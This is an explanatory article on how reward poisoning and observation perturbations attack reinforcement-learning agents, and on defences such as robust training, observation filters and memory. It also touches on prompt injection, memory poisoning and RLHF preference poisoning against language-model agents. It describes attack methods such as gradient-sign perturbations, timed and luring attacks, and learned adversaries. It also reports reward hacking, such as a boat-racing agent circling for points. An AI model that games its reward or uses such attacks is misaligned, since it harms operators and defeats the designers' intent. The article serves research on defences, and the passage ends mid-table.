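# What makes autonomous agents vulnerable to reward and observation attacks

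## What are reward attacks and observation attacks, and which agents do they threaten?

An autonomous agent is a system that takes in data about its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out without asking a person at every step. Many agents learned to choose actions through reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to increase its total reward. An observation attack alters what an agent observes so that it acts wrongly. A reward attack, also called reward poisoning, alters the rewards an agent learns from so that it learns the wrong behaviour. Observation attacks threaten practically every agent, because an agent has to act on some input, whereas reward attacks threaten only agents that are still learning from rewards.

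A program that defends a company network shows where both attacks can enter. In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018) set a program to defend an example network of 32 nodes and 48 links. At each step the program receives 80 ones and zeros, which show whether an intruder holds each node and whether each link is on. It then picks one of 68 actions: isolate and patch a node, reconnect a node, move the critical server, or do nothing. The reward depends on whether the critical server has been compromised, how many nodes the server can still reach, how many nodes the intruder holds, and any penalty for moving the server.

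The ones and zeros come from a detection system. In an observation attack, an intruder tampers with that system so that it reports a captured machine as clean, which the program may then leave connected, or a clean machine as captured, which may lead the program to cut off a healthy part of the company. In a reward attack, the intruder might flip the sign of some rewards, so that the program records good decisions as bad ones. Because this program keeps training while it defends, those records shape its later decisions. The IEEE Computer Society's *Artificial Intelligence Is Empowering Cyberdefense* (2026) reports that security teams at Microsoft, CrowdStrike and elsewhere now deploy teams of AI agents to detect, isolate and patch threats, but an agent can do this work without learning from rewards on the job.

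### The agent loop

A network defender, a game-playing program and a self-driving car all run the same loop. The surroundings are in some state s, which includes everything about them that matters to the task. The agent receives an observation o, which may describe that state incompletely or incorrectly. Its policy π, a trained neural network in most modern agents, is the rule that uses the observation to give each available action a probability. The agent takes one action, a, and the surroundings move to a new state, s'. During training, the agent also receives a reward r. The loop then repeats from s'.

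Researchers write this loop as a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, with no further help from the history. An MDP has five parts:

- S, the set of possible states
- A, the set of actions open to the agent
- p(s'|s,a), the probability that the surroundings move to s' when the agent takes action a in state s
- R, the reward function, which assigns a number to each such move
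- γ (gamma), the discount factor, usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less

With γ = 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps later than another counts for about a third as much. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted total, and two quantities keep track of it:

V(s) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, starting in s and following π

Q(s,a) = the same sum, but taking action a first and following π after that

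V is the value of a state, and Q is the value of an action in a state. An agent with accurate Q values for the best policy only needs to pick the action with the highest Q value. Q-learning, a common training method, finds these values by repeatedly moving each estimate of Q(s,a) towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest Q estimate in the next state.

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe an observation attack as a function ν that replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s). The attack leaves the policy π unchanged, but the agent now draws its action from π(a|ν(s)), while the environment continues to evolve from the true s. They require ν(s) to lie in a set B(s) of permitted substitutes, such as the readings within a sensor's margin of error, because the problem would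 otherwise be trivial.

A reward attack changes the reward, r. Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) describe a car that should go straight and a rival who changes the reward for an action from +1 to −1. In Q-learning, the false reward enters the estimate for that action, then spreads to the estimates for earlier states, because each of those includes the value of the next state. The resulting policy can choose the wrong action even when its observations are accurate.

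The loop also makes mistakes accumulate. A wrong action puts the agent in a state it would not otherwise have reached, and the agent makes its next decision from there. When a program that labels photographs makes an error, the error doesn't affect how it labels the next photograph. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats compounding mistakes as a main difference between attacks on agents and attacks on ordinary classifiers.

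Some related attacks fit neither definition cleanly. *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018), an early survey of the field, distinguishes the environment from the sensors. An attacker who rearranges obstacles on a road changes the true state, so a car that swerves has observed correctly, whereas blinding the car's camera with a laser changes only the observation. The distinction isn't always sharp, since a false lane marking is a real change to the road but misleads the car through its camera. An attacker might also tamper with the actuator, which carries out the action, even though both the observation and the policy may be fine.

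### Training and use, perturbation and poisoning

A channel is a path by which data reach an agent. What an attacker can do with one depends heavily on whether the agent is still learning. Many agents have a frozen policy, which no longer learns once it is in use. A frozen policy does not use rewards, so a false reward at that stage has no effect on the agent's actions. An online learner, such as the network defender, keeps updating its policy from the rewards it receives while acting. An offline learner trains only on a fixed set of recorded experience. Its rewards are stored in a file, which an attacker can edit without access to the running agent.

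The terms "perturbation" and "poisoning" are easy to confuse because one describes the size of a change and the other describes how long its effect lasts, so a single alteration can be both. A perturbation is a small, bounded change to an observation or a reward. Poisoning corrupts the data an agent learns from or stores, so the effect outlasts the change. Suppose an intruder falsifies a single reading for one step. If the agent has a frozen policy and no memory, its decisions are no longer affected once the reading is correct again, even if damage to the network remains. An online learner stores the false reading in its experience memory, the record of past steps that it trains on, and may learn from it many times.

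An attacker can poison an agent's training without access to the rewards. In a follow-up on network defence, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019) consider an attacker who falsifies only node readings during training. Instead of the correct step (s, a, s', r), the agent records and learns from (s, a, s' + δ, r'), where δ stands for the false readings and r' is the changed reward.

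The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses "evasion" for altering the inputs to a deployed model and "poisoning" for attacks at the training stage. A backdoor is a behaviour planted in training that appears only when the agent observes a chosen trigger. The attacker must poison the training data and later alter the deployed agent's inputs to include the trigger.

*Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes access to an agent's training as very difficult to obtain and assumes an attacker who can reach the agent only after deployment. That seems fair for a controller that a company trains in its own simulator, but it is a poor assumption for an online learner, which keeps training after deployment, and for a language model trained on text from across the internet. NIST lists such text among the data that attackers can manipulate.

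### What an attacker knows and what an attacker can change

A threat model states what an attacker knows, can alter and wants. Without one, a claim that an agent is "robust" means very little.

Attacks are also classified by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the network's trained values. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the internals but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker falls anywhere in between, for instance knowing the network's structure but not its trained values. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, and NIST classes it as white-box.

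Black-box attackers can train a surrogate, a stand-in for the target, and work out their alterations on it. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that training a surrogate from scratch requires access to the original training environment, and that copying the target's behaviour requires either records of what it observed and did or a chance to query it. The attacker in Han and colleagues' 2019 work is relatively weak. It sees 34 or 51 of the network's 100 nodes, cannot look inside the defender's model, trains a surrogate on the visible part and can falsify only a few readings at each step.

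White-box attackers may be rare in practice, but researchers study them to find the worst case. A successful white-box attack shows that a weakness exists, but not whether an attacker without inside knowledge of the agent could exploit it. It is riskier to conclude that an agent is safe because it withstood a black-box attack, since the attacker may have used a poor surrogate model.

An attacker may be able to watch an agent, tamper with it, or both. One who can only watch may still reconstruct the agent's policy from its behaviour and use the copy later. According to Behzadan and Munir, one who can tamper may target the environment, the sensors, the reward signal, the experience memory or the actuator. They also include a budget that limits the attacker's changes, such as a maximum number of altered pixels per image or of altered images per run. A single alteration can corrupt both the observation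 and the reward. For example, if a car's reward depends on its distance from a destination, and the car measures that distance by satellite positioning, a false positioning signal corrupts both.

Attackers also differ in their goals. In an untargeted attack, the attacker only wants the agent to perform worse, which researchers can measure by the drop in total reward. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the agent to take a particular action or follow a particular policy. Researchers usually measure this by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. A targeted attack may succeed every time while barely reducing the agent's total reward.

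### Reward hacking needs no attacker

A reward can also lead an agent astray when nobody has tampered with it. Reward hacking, or specification gaming, occurs when an agent finds an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent trained on a boat-racing game. Although the scoring program worked as written, the agent circled in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly for points, and lost every race.

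*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides such cases by where the fault lies. In some, the reward is wrong, and the agent earns it by doing something the designers never wanted. In others, the reward is reasonable, but the training environment has a bug or a missing rule that lets the agent skip the task. *Countdown-Code* (2026) stresses that the model is optimising what its designers asked it to optimise, so hacking can emerge in an otherwise well-behaved model.

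Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, formally define reward hacking by comparing the true reward, which captures what the designers want, with a proxy, the reward used in training. A proxy is unhackable if raising the expected proxy total can never lower the expected true total. If the agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward gives the agent nothing to learn from. Restricting which policies the agent may use makes the condition easier to meet.

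In a reward attack, by contrast, an outsider changes the rewards on purpose. The two can look identical to the agent. Everitt and colleagues model bugs, faulty sensors and hijacked channels all as a corruption function, which turns the true reward in each state into the observed one, and they show why an agent cannot in general undo it. If rewards run from 0 to 1, then for any world with a true reward and a corruption function, there is a second world in which every true reward is reversed (0.9 becomes 0.1) and the corruption function reverses it back before applying the first world's corruption. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and so behaves the same way in both, which means that the more true reward it earns in one, the less it earns in the other. It can rule out one of the worlds only with an outside assumption, for example that the observed reward is always correct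 in certain states.

Designers deal with reward hacking by rewriting the reward or repairing the environment, and with a reward attack by guarding the channel that carries the reward. Neither remedy can replace the other, because a secure channel still delivers a badly written reward, and an intruder can still replace the output of a well-written one if the channel is unguarded. Observations can also be wrong by accident or because of an attack. Behzadan and Munir note that deliberate changes to sensor input can make a driving agent collide even when its policy is provably safe.

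### Four questions to ask of any design

A design's exposure is how much an outsider can change the agent's behavior by altering a channel. It depends mostly on who can write to the channel, how strongly the agent's actions depend on it, how long an alteration lasts, and what the agent is allowed to do.

Write access depends partly on who supplies the data. The network defender relies on reports about machines that an intruder may already control. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, ranks the sources of instruction for a language-model agent from most to least trusted as developer, operator, user and environment, and argues that most agents in practice trust the environment far more than its rank deserves. This excess trust makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker plants text in material that a language model reads and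 the model follows it as an instruction.

How much an agent depends on its observations is a property of its policy, π. It can be assessed by comparing π's action probabilities on the true observation with those on the altered one. If they barely differ, an attacker gains little from write access to the observations. An agent that ignored its input would be immune to observation attacks but useless, so the practical aim is for small or local alterations to have small effects.

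The effect of a false sensor reading may last a single step, while the effect of a false reward lasts until someone retrains the policy on clean data. Chu sorts attacks on language-model agents by the time between planting the attack and the harm it causes: within one call to the model, within a session, across sessions through stored memory, or with no session limit, as when the model's trained weights are corrupted. Attacks through memory are hard to detect because the planting looks like an ordinary write and the harm begins with an ordinary read, often weeks later.

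Tight permissions also reduce the damage a wrong decision can do, though they don't make one less likely. The network defender can isolate only one node per step, which limits the damage from any one false reading, although it can cut off a healthy node at every step if the false readings continue. A language-model agent with access to files, code and payments has no such natural limit, and some of its actions are irreversible.

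### Which channels each design leaves open

The table lists the channels an attacker could write to in six common agent designs. It does not cover how easy those channels are to reach.

| Design | Channels open in training | Channels open in use |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen controller: learns by reinforcement, then stops | Observations, rewards, experience memory | Observations |
| Online learner: goes on learning while it acts | Observations, rewards, experience memory | The same three, because training continues |
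| Offline learner: trains on a fixed record | Recorded observations, actions and rewards | Observations |
| Imitation-trained robot: copies demonstrations | Recorded observations and the demonstrator's actions; no reward | Camera images and other sensor readings, spoken or written commands |
| World-model agent: uses a learned predictor of what happens next to judge or plan actions | Experience that trains the predictor; rewards, where it learns to predict them | Observations, which also set the starting point for its predictions |
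| Language-model agent: a language model with tools and often a memory | Training text, demonstrations, human preferences and other rewards | User messages, web pages, tool results, stored memory, messages from other agents |

Every design in the table is open to attack during training, even those with no reward to attack. This fits NIST's position that data poisoning applies to every learning paradigm. An imitation-trained robot is immune to reward attacks in the strict sense, but an attacker can achieve much the same effect by altering the demonstrations, because the robot learns from demonstrated actions as other agents learn from rewards.

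For language models, the reward often starts as a human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and training turns their preferences into a signal that the model learns to satisfy. The preference records are therefore a reward channel, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies an attacker who corrupts them. "Offline" means that the records are complete before training starts.

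Real systems also move between rows. A company may ship a frozen controller and retrain it every month on logs from the field. Between retrainings, false observations can mislead the controller only temporarily. If they are still in the logs at the next retraining, they poison the training data.

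## Why can a small change in what an agent sees change what it does?

An agent's choice often comes down to which of two numbers is larger. A change too small for a person to notice can reverse their order if it nudges many inputs at once. The linear case shows how. Suppose an agent chooses between braking and accelerating from a list of inputs x, and the value of braking exceeds the value of accelerating by

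gap = w·x + b

Here w·x is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its own weight, and b is a constant. The agent brakes when the gap is positive. An attacker who can change each input by at most ε (epsilon) reduces the gap the most by lowering every input with a positive weight and raising every input with a negative one, each by ε. The gap then falls by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), which is ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights.

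With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the gap falls by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1, although each input contributes only 0.0001. A gap of 0.05 becomes −0.05, and the agent accelerates. With ten inputs, the same attack would move the gap by only 0.001. An attacker can therefore move the gap further when the observation is large, such as a camera image, unless the weights are correspondingly smaller.

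Random noise of the same size is almost harmless. If each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes cancel out and the gap typically moves by about 0.003. A fluctuation would have to be nearly 16 times as large to reverse a gap of 0.05. Testing a controller against ordinary sensor noise may therefore never reveal the weakness.

The weights' absolute values add up to 10, so no change smaller than 0.05/10 = 0.005 per input can reverse this decision. With a wider gap or smaller weights, reversing it would take a larger change.

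Neural networks, though nonlinear, are often close to linear over surprisingly large regions, as Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) note in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. The attack they use, the fast gradient sign method, calculates how the network's output responds to a tiny change in each input, then moves every input by a small amount, ε, in the harmful direction.

An attacker can reverse important decisions as well as close ones, because a network's output can change much more than the true values do. If the agent's values are accurate, a gap of 0.05 means that accelerating once and acting well afterwards reduces total reward by only 0.05. But mistakes compound, so working out the total damage requires a model of the whole run.

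### An adversary that chooses the observation

Zhang and colleagues built such a model in 2020, the state-adversarial MDP, or SA-MDP. It is an ordinary MDP plus an adversary, which at each step shows the agent some state ŝ from the permitted set B(s). The value of a fixed policy π under the most damaging adversary satisfies a worst-case version of the Bellman equation, the standard equation that ties the value of a state to the values of the states that follow it:

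Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γṼ(s′)]

The bracket holds the immediate reward plus the discounted worst-case value of the next state. The two sums average it over the agent's possible actions and the possible next states, and the minimum picks the false observation that makes this average lowest. The false state ŝ appears only in the policy, while the rewards and transitions depend on the true state s. For a fixed policy, anyone who knows the environment can find the worst-case values by starting with a guess for Ṽ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge.

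The partially observable MDP is an older model of agents that see imperfectly. In it, each state produces each observation with a fixed probability, so an agent can use its observations to estimate how likely each state is. An SA-MDP has no such fixed probabilities, because the adversary chooses false observations based on the agent's policy and may choose different ones if the policy changes. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) explains that the problem becomes an ordinary partially observable MDP only if the adversary's behaviour is fixed.

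### What a guarantee costs in a two-state world

Suppose a world has two states, Left and Right, and two actions, left and right. The agent earns 1 at each step where its action matches the state, and 0 otherwise. The state never changes, the discount factor is 0.9, and the adversary can show the agent either state. The agent has no memory, so it acts only on the current observation.

Without interference, a policy that matches its action to the observation earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If an adversary shows the agent Right whenever the state is Left, and Left whenever it is Right, the agent chooses the wrong action at every step and earns 0. The worst-case equation becomes Ṽ(Left) = 0 + 0.9Ṽ(Left), so Ṽ(Left) = 0.

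An agent that ignores its observation and flips a coin earns 0.5 per step on average. Its value satisfies Ṽ = 0.5 + 0.9Ṽ, so Ṽ = 5. The adversary cannot lower this value, because the agent behaves the same way whatever it observes. An agent that always goes left is equally immune to the adversary, but it earns nothing if the state is Right.

| Policy | Value in Left / Right, no attack | Value in Left / Right, under attack |
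|---|---|---|
| Match the observation | 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 |
| Always go left | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| Flip a coin | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 |

No memoryless policy does better than the coin in both states. Let p be the probability that the agent goes left when it observes Left, and q the probability that it goes left when it observes Right. Under attack, the policy is worth 10 × min(p, q) in Left and 10 × (1 − max(p, q)) in Right. These two values never add up to more than 10, so if one is above 5, the other must be below 5.

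An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that is best in every state. Zhang and colleagues prove that an SA-MDP may have no policy that is best in every state, and that a random policy can beat every deterministic one. In their example, which has three states and a discount factor of 0.99, the value of the best ordinary policy falls from 100 to 0 under attack, while a policy that chooses actions by coin flip has a value of 50 with or without the attack.

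Robustness can therefore reduce ordinary performance. The coin flip guarantees 5, but that is half of what the agent could earn without an attack. If an attacker completely corrupts fewer than half of all runs and leaves the rest untouched, the matching policy still earns more on average. An owner would choose the coin flip only if attacks were common or a total failure were intolerable.

This example is extreme because the false observation hides everything the agent needs to know. If the same action were best in every state in B(s), the agent could treat those states alike without losing any reward.

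Zhang and colleagues also bound the loss in value using how much false observations change the policy's action probabilities. They measure this change with the total variation distance, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when no action is possible under both. The loss is at most the largest such distance over all states and permitted false observations, multiplied by 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × the largest possible reward. In the two-state world this multiplier is 182, although the agent can lose at most 10. The bound is too loose to certify much, but it suggests training the policy to respond similarly to neighbouring observations.

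### From attacks on every frame to learned attackers

Huang and colleagues were the first to attack trained policies in use. They trained agents to play four Atari games with three algorithms: DQN, which learns Q values and takes the action with the highest one, and TRPO and A3C, which learn action probabilities directly. Each agent received the last four screens, shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, or 28,224 inputs in total. In many cases, an ε of 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more.

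A change that small is less than one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so saving the picture in that format would erase it. The attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the agent's software, after it converts the screen image. A slightly larger change of exactly one brightness step (ε = 1/255) avoids this problem. With a change of that size, Zhang and colleagues lowered a DQN agent's Pong score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst.

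DQN agents were the most vulnerable in Huang and colleagues' tests. Perturbations calculated on one agent also harmed others that had learned the same game, even through a different algorithm, although the effect weakened as the attacker knew less about the target. For the same total perturbation budget, large changes to a few pixels did more harm than small changes to every pixel. In Pong, the best such attack drew a fake ball below the real one.

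These attacks altered every frame. In the same year, Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, independently fooled an A3C agent at Pong and used value estimates to guide the attack. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked how few frames an attacker needs to alter. In Pong, the exact position of the paddle hardly matters while the ball is far away, so most perturbations have little effect. Across five Atari games, their timed attack reduced the reward of both DQN and A3C agents as much as attacking every frame did, while altering only a quarter as many frames. An average error rate over all frames would therefore understate the danger, and an alarm that sounds only after many suspicious frames could miss the attack.

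Lin and colleagues also designed a targeted version, the "enchanting" attack, which lures an agent into a state the attacker chooses. The attacker plans a sequence of actions that leads there, then calculates a perturbation for each step to make the agent take the planned action. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time.

All of these methods rely on some rule of thumb about what will hurt the agent. Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead trained the attacker with reinforcement learning. If the agent's policy is frozen, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP, so any reinforcement-learning algorithm can train it. The attacker's state is the true state, its action is the false observation it shows the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Training requires no access to the agent's internals, but it does require running the agent many times and knowing the agent's reward.

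Neural networks are only part of the problem. In one small grid world, the agent stores its policy as a table instead of a network, and without interference it walks straight to its target. An adversary trained to shift the agent's reported position by one cell in any of four directions leads it into the same trap over and over. The policy was the best one for an agent that always knows where it is, but it passes close to traps that an agent unsure of its position should avoid.

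On simulated robots, earlier attacks mostly made the agent stop, whereas the learned attack makes it run the wrong way. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, give comparable figures for Ant, a four-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. Its reward was 5,381 without interference, 1,097 under the strongest attack from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 work, and −1,398 under the learned attack. A newer attack, in which a learned adversary picks the direction of the change and a gradient calculation determines the rest, reduced the reward to −3,107.

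The same experiments show that random noise does much less harm than a learned attack under the same limit on each input, as in the linear case. Hopper, a one-legged robot, earned a reward of 3,081 normally, 2,923 under random perturbations (a loss of 5%), and 79 under the learned attack. An agent tested only against weak attacks may therefore be much less robust than it appears.

### Training agents to withstand false observations

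Training a controller on attacked observations, the obvious remedy, can make it perform much worse. Zhang and colleagues trained Hopper with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the agent earned a reward of 3,168 without an attack and 733 under the strongest of five attacks. When they attacked half of the training steps, the resulting agent hardly learned to hop, earning 174 without an attack and 42 under attack.

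They had more success when they added a penalty to ordinary training. The penalty, which they derived directly from their bound, grows with the largest change in the policy's behaviour that any observation in B(s) can cause. In the linear example, it would favour smaller weights and wider gaps. The penalised Hopper agent earned 3,704 unattacked and 1,224 under the strongest attack. At Pong, a penalised DQN agent kept its perfect score of 21, and the researchers proved that no permitted perturbation would have changed any of its actions. Such proofs are harder to obtain for harder games, and in RoadRunner they covered fewer than half of the actions.

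Other researchers have since tried to guarantee an agent's total reward, not just its individual decisions. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) calculates a guaranteed minimum for this reward, on a measure that also penalises variable results. The guarantee holds when the agent adds random noise to its own observations and there is a fixed limit on how much the attacker can alter them over the whole run. Training the agent to avoid risk generally raised the guaranteed minimum at first, but beyond a certain point lowered it again because the agent became too cautious to earn much.

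Li, Lv and colleagues investigated what causes the trade-off between robustness and ordinary reward. They compared ordinary PPO training with worst-case training, in which the agent learns against the strongest adversary available, and with their own method, BARPO. The table gives the reward without an attack and the lowest reward under six attacks. Each entry is for the median of 17 trained agents.

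| Simulated robot | Ordinary training | Worst-case training | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Worst-case training reduced the ordinary reward by 32% to 72%. The percentage lost under attack is a poor measure on its own, because a robot that stood still would lose nothing. The worst-case Ant loses only about 4% when attacked, mainly because its reward was already so low.

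Li and colleagues argue that most of this loss in performance is avoidable. If no permitted perturbation changes which action is best, the policy that is best without an attack is also best under attack. They attribute the loss to the training process, which improves a policy through many small changes and stops when no small change helps. A very strong adversary makes most partly trained policies score very badly. Training then gets stuck at mediocre but safe policies because the policies around them are worse. Even in a toy problem with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies ended up at a poor solution.

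BARPO therefore combines ordinary training with training against a milder adversary, which looks for the false observation that changes the agent's behaviour most, whether or not the change is harmful. The results support the diagnosis, since ordinary reward recovers almost completely and worst-case reward also rises. But BARPO agents still lose between a third and two-thirds of their reward under the strongest attack. The assumption that perturbations never change the best action is also somewhat doubtful, because it restricts the attacker. It fails in the two-state world and in any situation where a slight error in position separates a safe move from a fatal one.

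*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a narrow bridge. If the agent has another route, strong attacks near the bridge help by teaching it to take the detour. If the bridge is the only way across, strong attacks make the task impossible, and the agent has no successes to learn from. The paper's method therefore varies the strength of the training attacks from place to place. A number α between 0 and 1 sets how much of the reward must remain obtainable. If an action is worth 10 without an attack and 2 under the worst one, α = 0.6 means that an agent adapted to the attack could still obtain 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8.

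In tests on HalfCheetah, α = 0.6 worked best. Agents trained against one fixed attack strength coped with that strength but not with much weaker or stronger ones. Training with random strengths gave broader protection, but the adaptive method gave more and also preserved more of the ordinary reward. The main comparison covers one simulated robot and three training runs per setting, so the ranking could change on other tasks.

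Some designers change other parts of the process. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) combines attacked inputs with the 2020 penalty, then releases the version of the model that scores highest under attack instead of the one with the highest ordinary reward. *TCRL* (2026) deals with agents that must earn reward while staying within a safety limit. It trains a separate network to estimate the worst-case safety cost, which matters because an attack could make a robot break its safety limit while barely reducing its reward.

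### Caution at the moment of acting

Training may not be the main source of protection. One existing defence keeps track of every state the agent could really be in, given what it has observed and done, and takes the action whose worst outcome over those states is least bad. It uses this rule both when learning value estimates and when acting on them. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, separated the two uses. They tested agents on a 5 × 5 grid where each move gives a reward of −1, gold gives +10 and a bomb gives −10, and where the attacker can misreport the agent's position by one cell. They repeated the experiment 500 times and scored each agent by its worst result with each of 21 trained attackers and with no attacker.

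The ordinary agent averaged −969 on this score, and the fully cautious one averaged −744. When the researchers kept the cautious agent's learned values but had it act in the ordinary way, its score fell to −976, no better than the ordinary agent's. Most of the protection came from the rule for choosing actions. Learning the values cautiously also helped in this grid, but had no measurable effect in a continuous version of it.

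When nobody attacked, the cautious agent did far worse than the ordinary one, averaging −687 against 7.35. With three or four possible positions to consider, some of them next to the bomb, it wavered until the 1,000-step limit in about 70% of the attack-free runs. In the continuous grid, where the attacker could shift the observed position by only half a step, the cautious agent averaged 3.67 without an attack, close to the ordinary agent's 4.08. Under one of the attacks designed for each agent, the cautious one still averaged 1.98 and the ordinary one −20.75. How much caution hurts performance seems to depend on how large the possible error is compared with the distances that matter in the task.

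A designer who cannot retrain an agent might instead filter its observations. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) compared such filters in 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence, on a lunar-landing game and a highway-driving simulator. They scored each combination across several attack strengths, where 1 is the agent's normal performance. The strongest attack on a lunar lander trained with the SAC algorithm lowered its score to 0.590, and averaging the last three observations raised it to 0.752. The same averaging cut the SAC highway driver's score from 1.004 to 0.530, although the attack had not hurt that agent.

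Some filters did far more harm than the attacks. A detector that replaces suspicious observations with the last one it classified as clean lowered a DQN lander's score from 0.793 to −2.018. Even the favourable results may be optimistic, because the benchmark calculates its perturbations from the policy alone. An adaptive attack that accounted for the averaging could well be more effective.

In the benchmark, the highway-driving agent trained with PPO scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and with every filter. Mohan and colleagues do not explain why, but a policy that ignored its observations would also score the same under every attack.

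## Does memory or a learned model of the world protect an agent from false observations?

Memory protects an agent when the agent can use it to work out the true state from something the attacker cannot falsify, such as a known starting point. It does not help when all the agent's information about the state comes through the attacked channel. It can also make an attack more harmful, because a false observation may stay in memory after the attack stops.

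Memory can fully protect an agent in a variant of the two-state world where the state alternates between Left and Right and the agent knows that every run starts in Left. Under attack, the best an agent without memory can do is always go left. It is then correct at every other step and earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. An agent that counts its steps can go left on the first, right on the second and so on, and earn the full 10 even when its observations are falsified, because it doesn't need them.

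Memory protects the agent here only because the agent knows its starting state. If a run is equally likely to start in either state, the adversary can report Left at every step. The agent then cannot tell which state it started in, however much it remembers, and averages 5.

Memory also helps in the grid world where an adversary repeatedly led an ordinary policy into the same trap. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues calculated a policy for that grid with only eight internal memory states, and it earned close to the perfect reward. But they held the adversary's behaviour fixed during the calculation, and an adversary that adapted to the new policy might do better.

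### What memory can guarantee

*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) proves that in some SA-MDPs no policy is best from every starting state, even if the agent remembers everything it has observed and done. The 2020 work on SA-MDPs had left open whether an agent with memory always has such a policy.

The original two-state world, in which the state never changes, shows why. Always going one way guarantees 10 from the matching state, so a policy that was best from both starts would have to guarantee 10 from both. But the adversary can report Left at every step from either start, so the agent has the same history in both cases and cannot act differently. Kaplowitz and colleagues apply this idea to the three-state example from 2020. To earn anything from one of the states, the agent must at some point try a second action. But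 if the agent starts in another state, where the second action loses reward, the adversary can reproduce the reports that lead up to that choice.

A best policy exists once the probabilities of the starting states are fixed. It is one half of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither the agent nor the adversary can do better by changing only its own strategy. Kaplowitz and colleagues give the first method for computing such pairs approximately. They split each step so that the adversary first chooses a report and the agent then chooses an action, which turns the problem into a type of game that an existing solver can handle. The solver keeps a lower and an upper bound on what the agent can guarantee, and explores the game until the bounds are close together.

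The largest game they solved was randomly generated, with 3.1 million states, four actions per step and a depth of 10. Solving it took about 37 minutes on one laptop processor core and 8.6 GB of memory. Every two extra steps of depth multiplied the running time by roughly 20 to 40, so this solver is too slow to find exact solutions for runs of hundreds of steps.

They also looked 12 decisions ahead in Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, with each decision lasting 30 frames. From the game's standard start, the agent could play optimally without looking at the screen, much like the agent that counts its steps, so the researchers started the game in one of two positions that the adversary could make look alike. The agent could then earn 0.857 without an adversary, 0.759 against one when neither side had memory, and 0.817 when both did, which means memory recovered about 60% of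 the loss.

Memory doesn't always help the agent, because the adversary can use it too. The same researchers built a two-step game in which the agent can guarantee 0.25 when neither side has memory, but 0 when both do. The adversary remembers the agent's first action and chooses its misreports accordingly, which hurts the agent more than its own memory helps.

### Trained networks with memory

For simulated robots, nobody can compute the best policy with memory, so researchers train a network with memory and attack it. Zhang and colleagues compared feedforward networks, which act on the current observation alone, with LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that carry an internal state from one step to the next. They trained some agents in the ordinary way and others against an adversary that learned alongside them. For some of the LSTMs, they also added a version of the 2020 penalty on large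 changes in behaviour. The table gives the reward without an attack and the lowest reward under six types of attack. Each entry is for the agent with the median robustness out of 21.

| Simulated robot | Feedforward, ordinary training | LSTM, ordinary training | Feedforward, trained against adversary | LSTM, trained against adversary | LSTM, adversary and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
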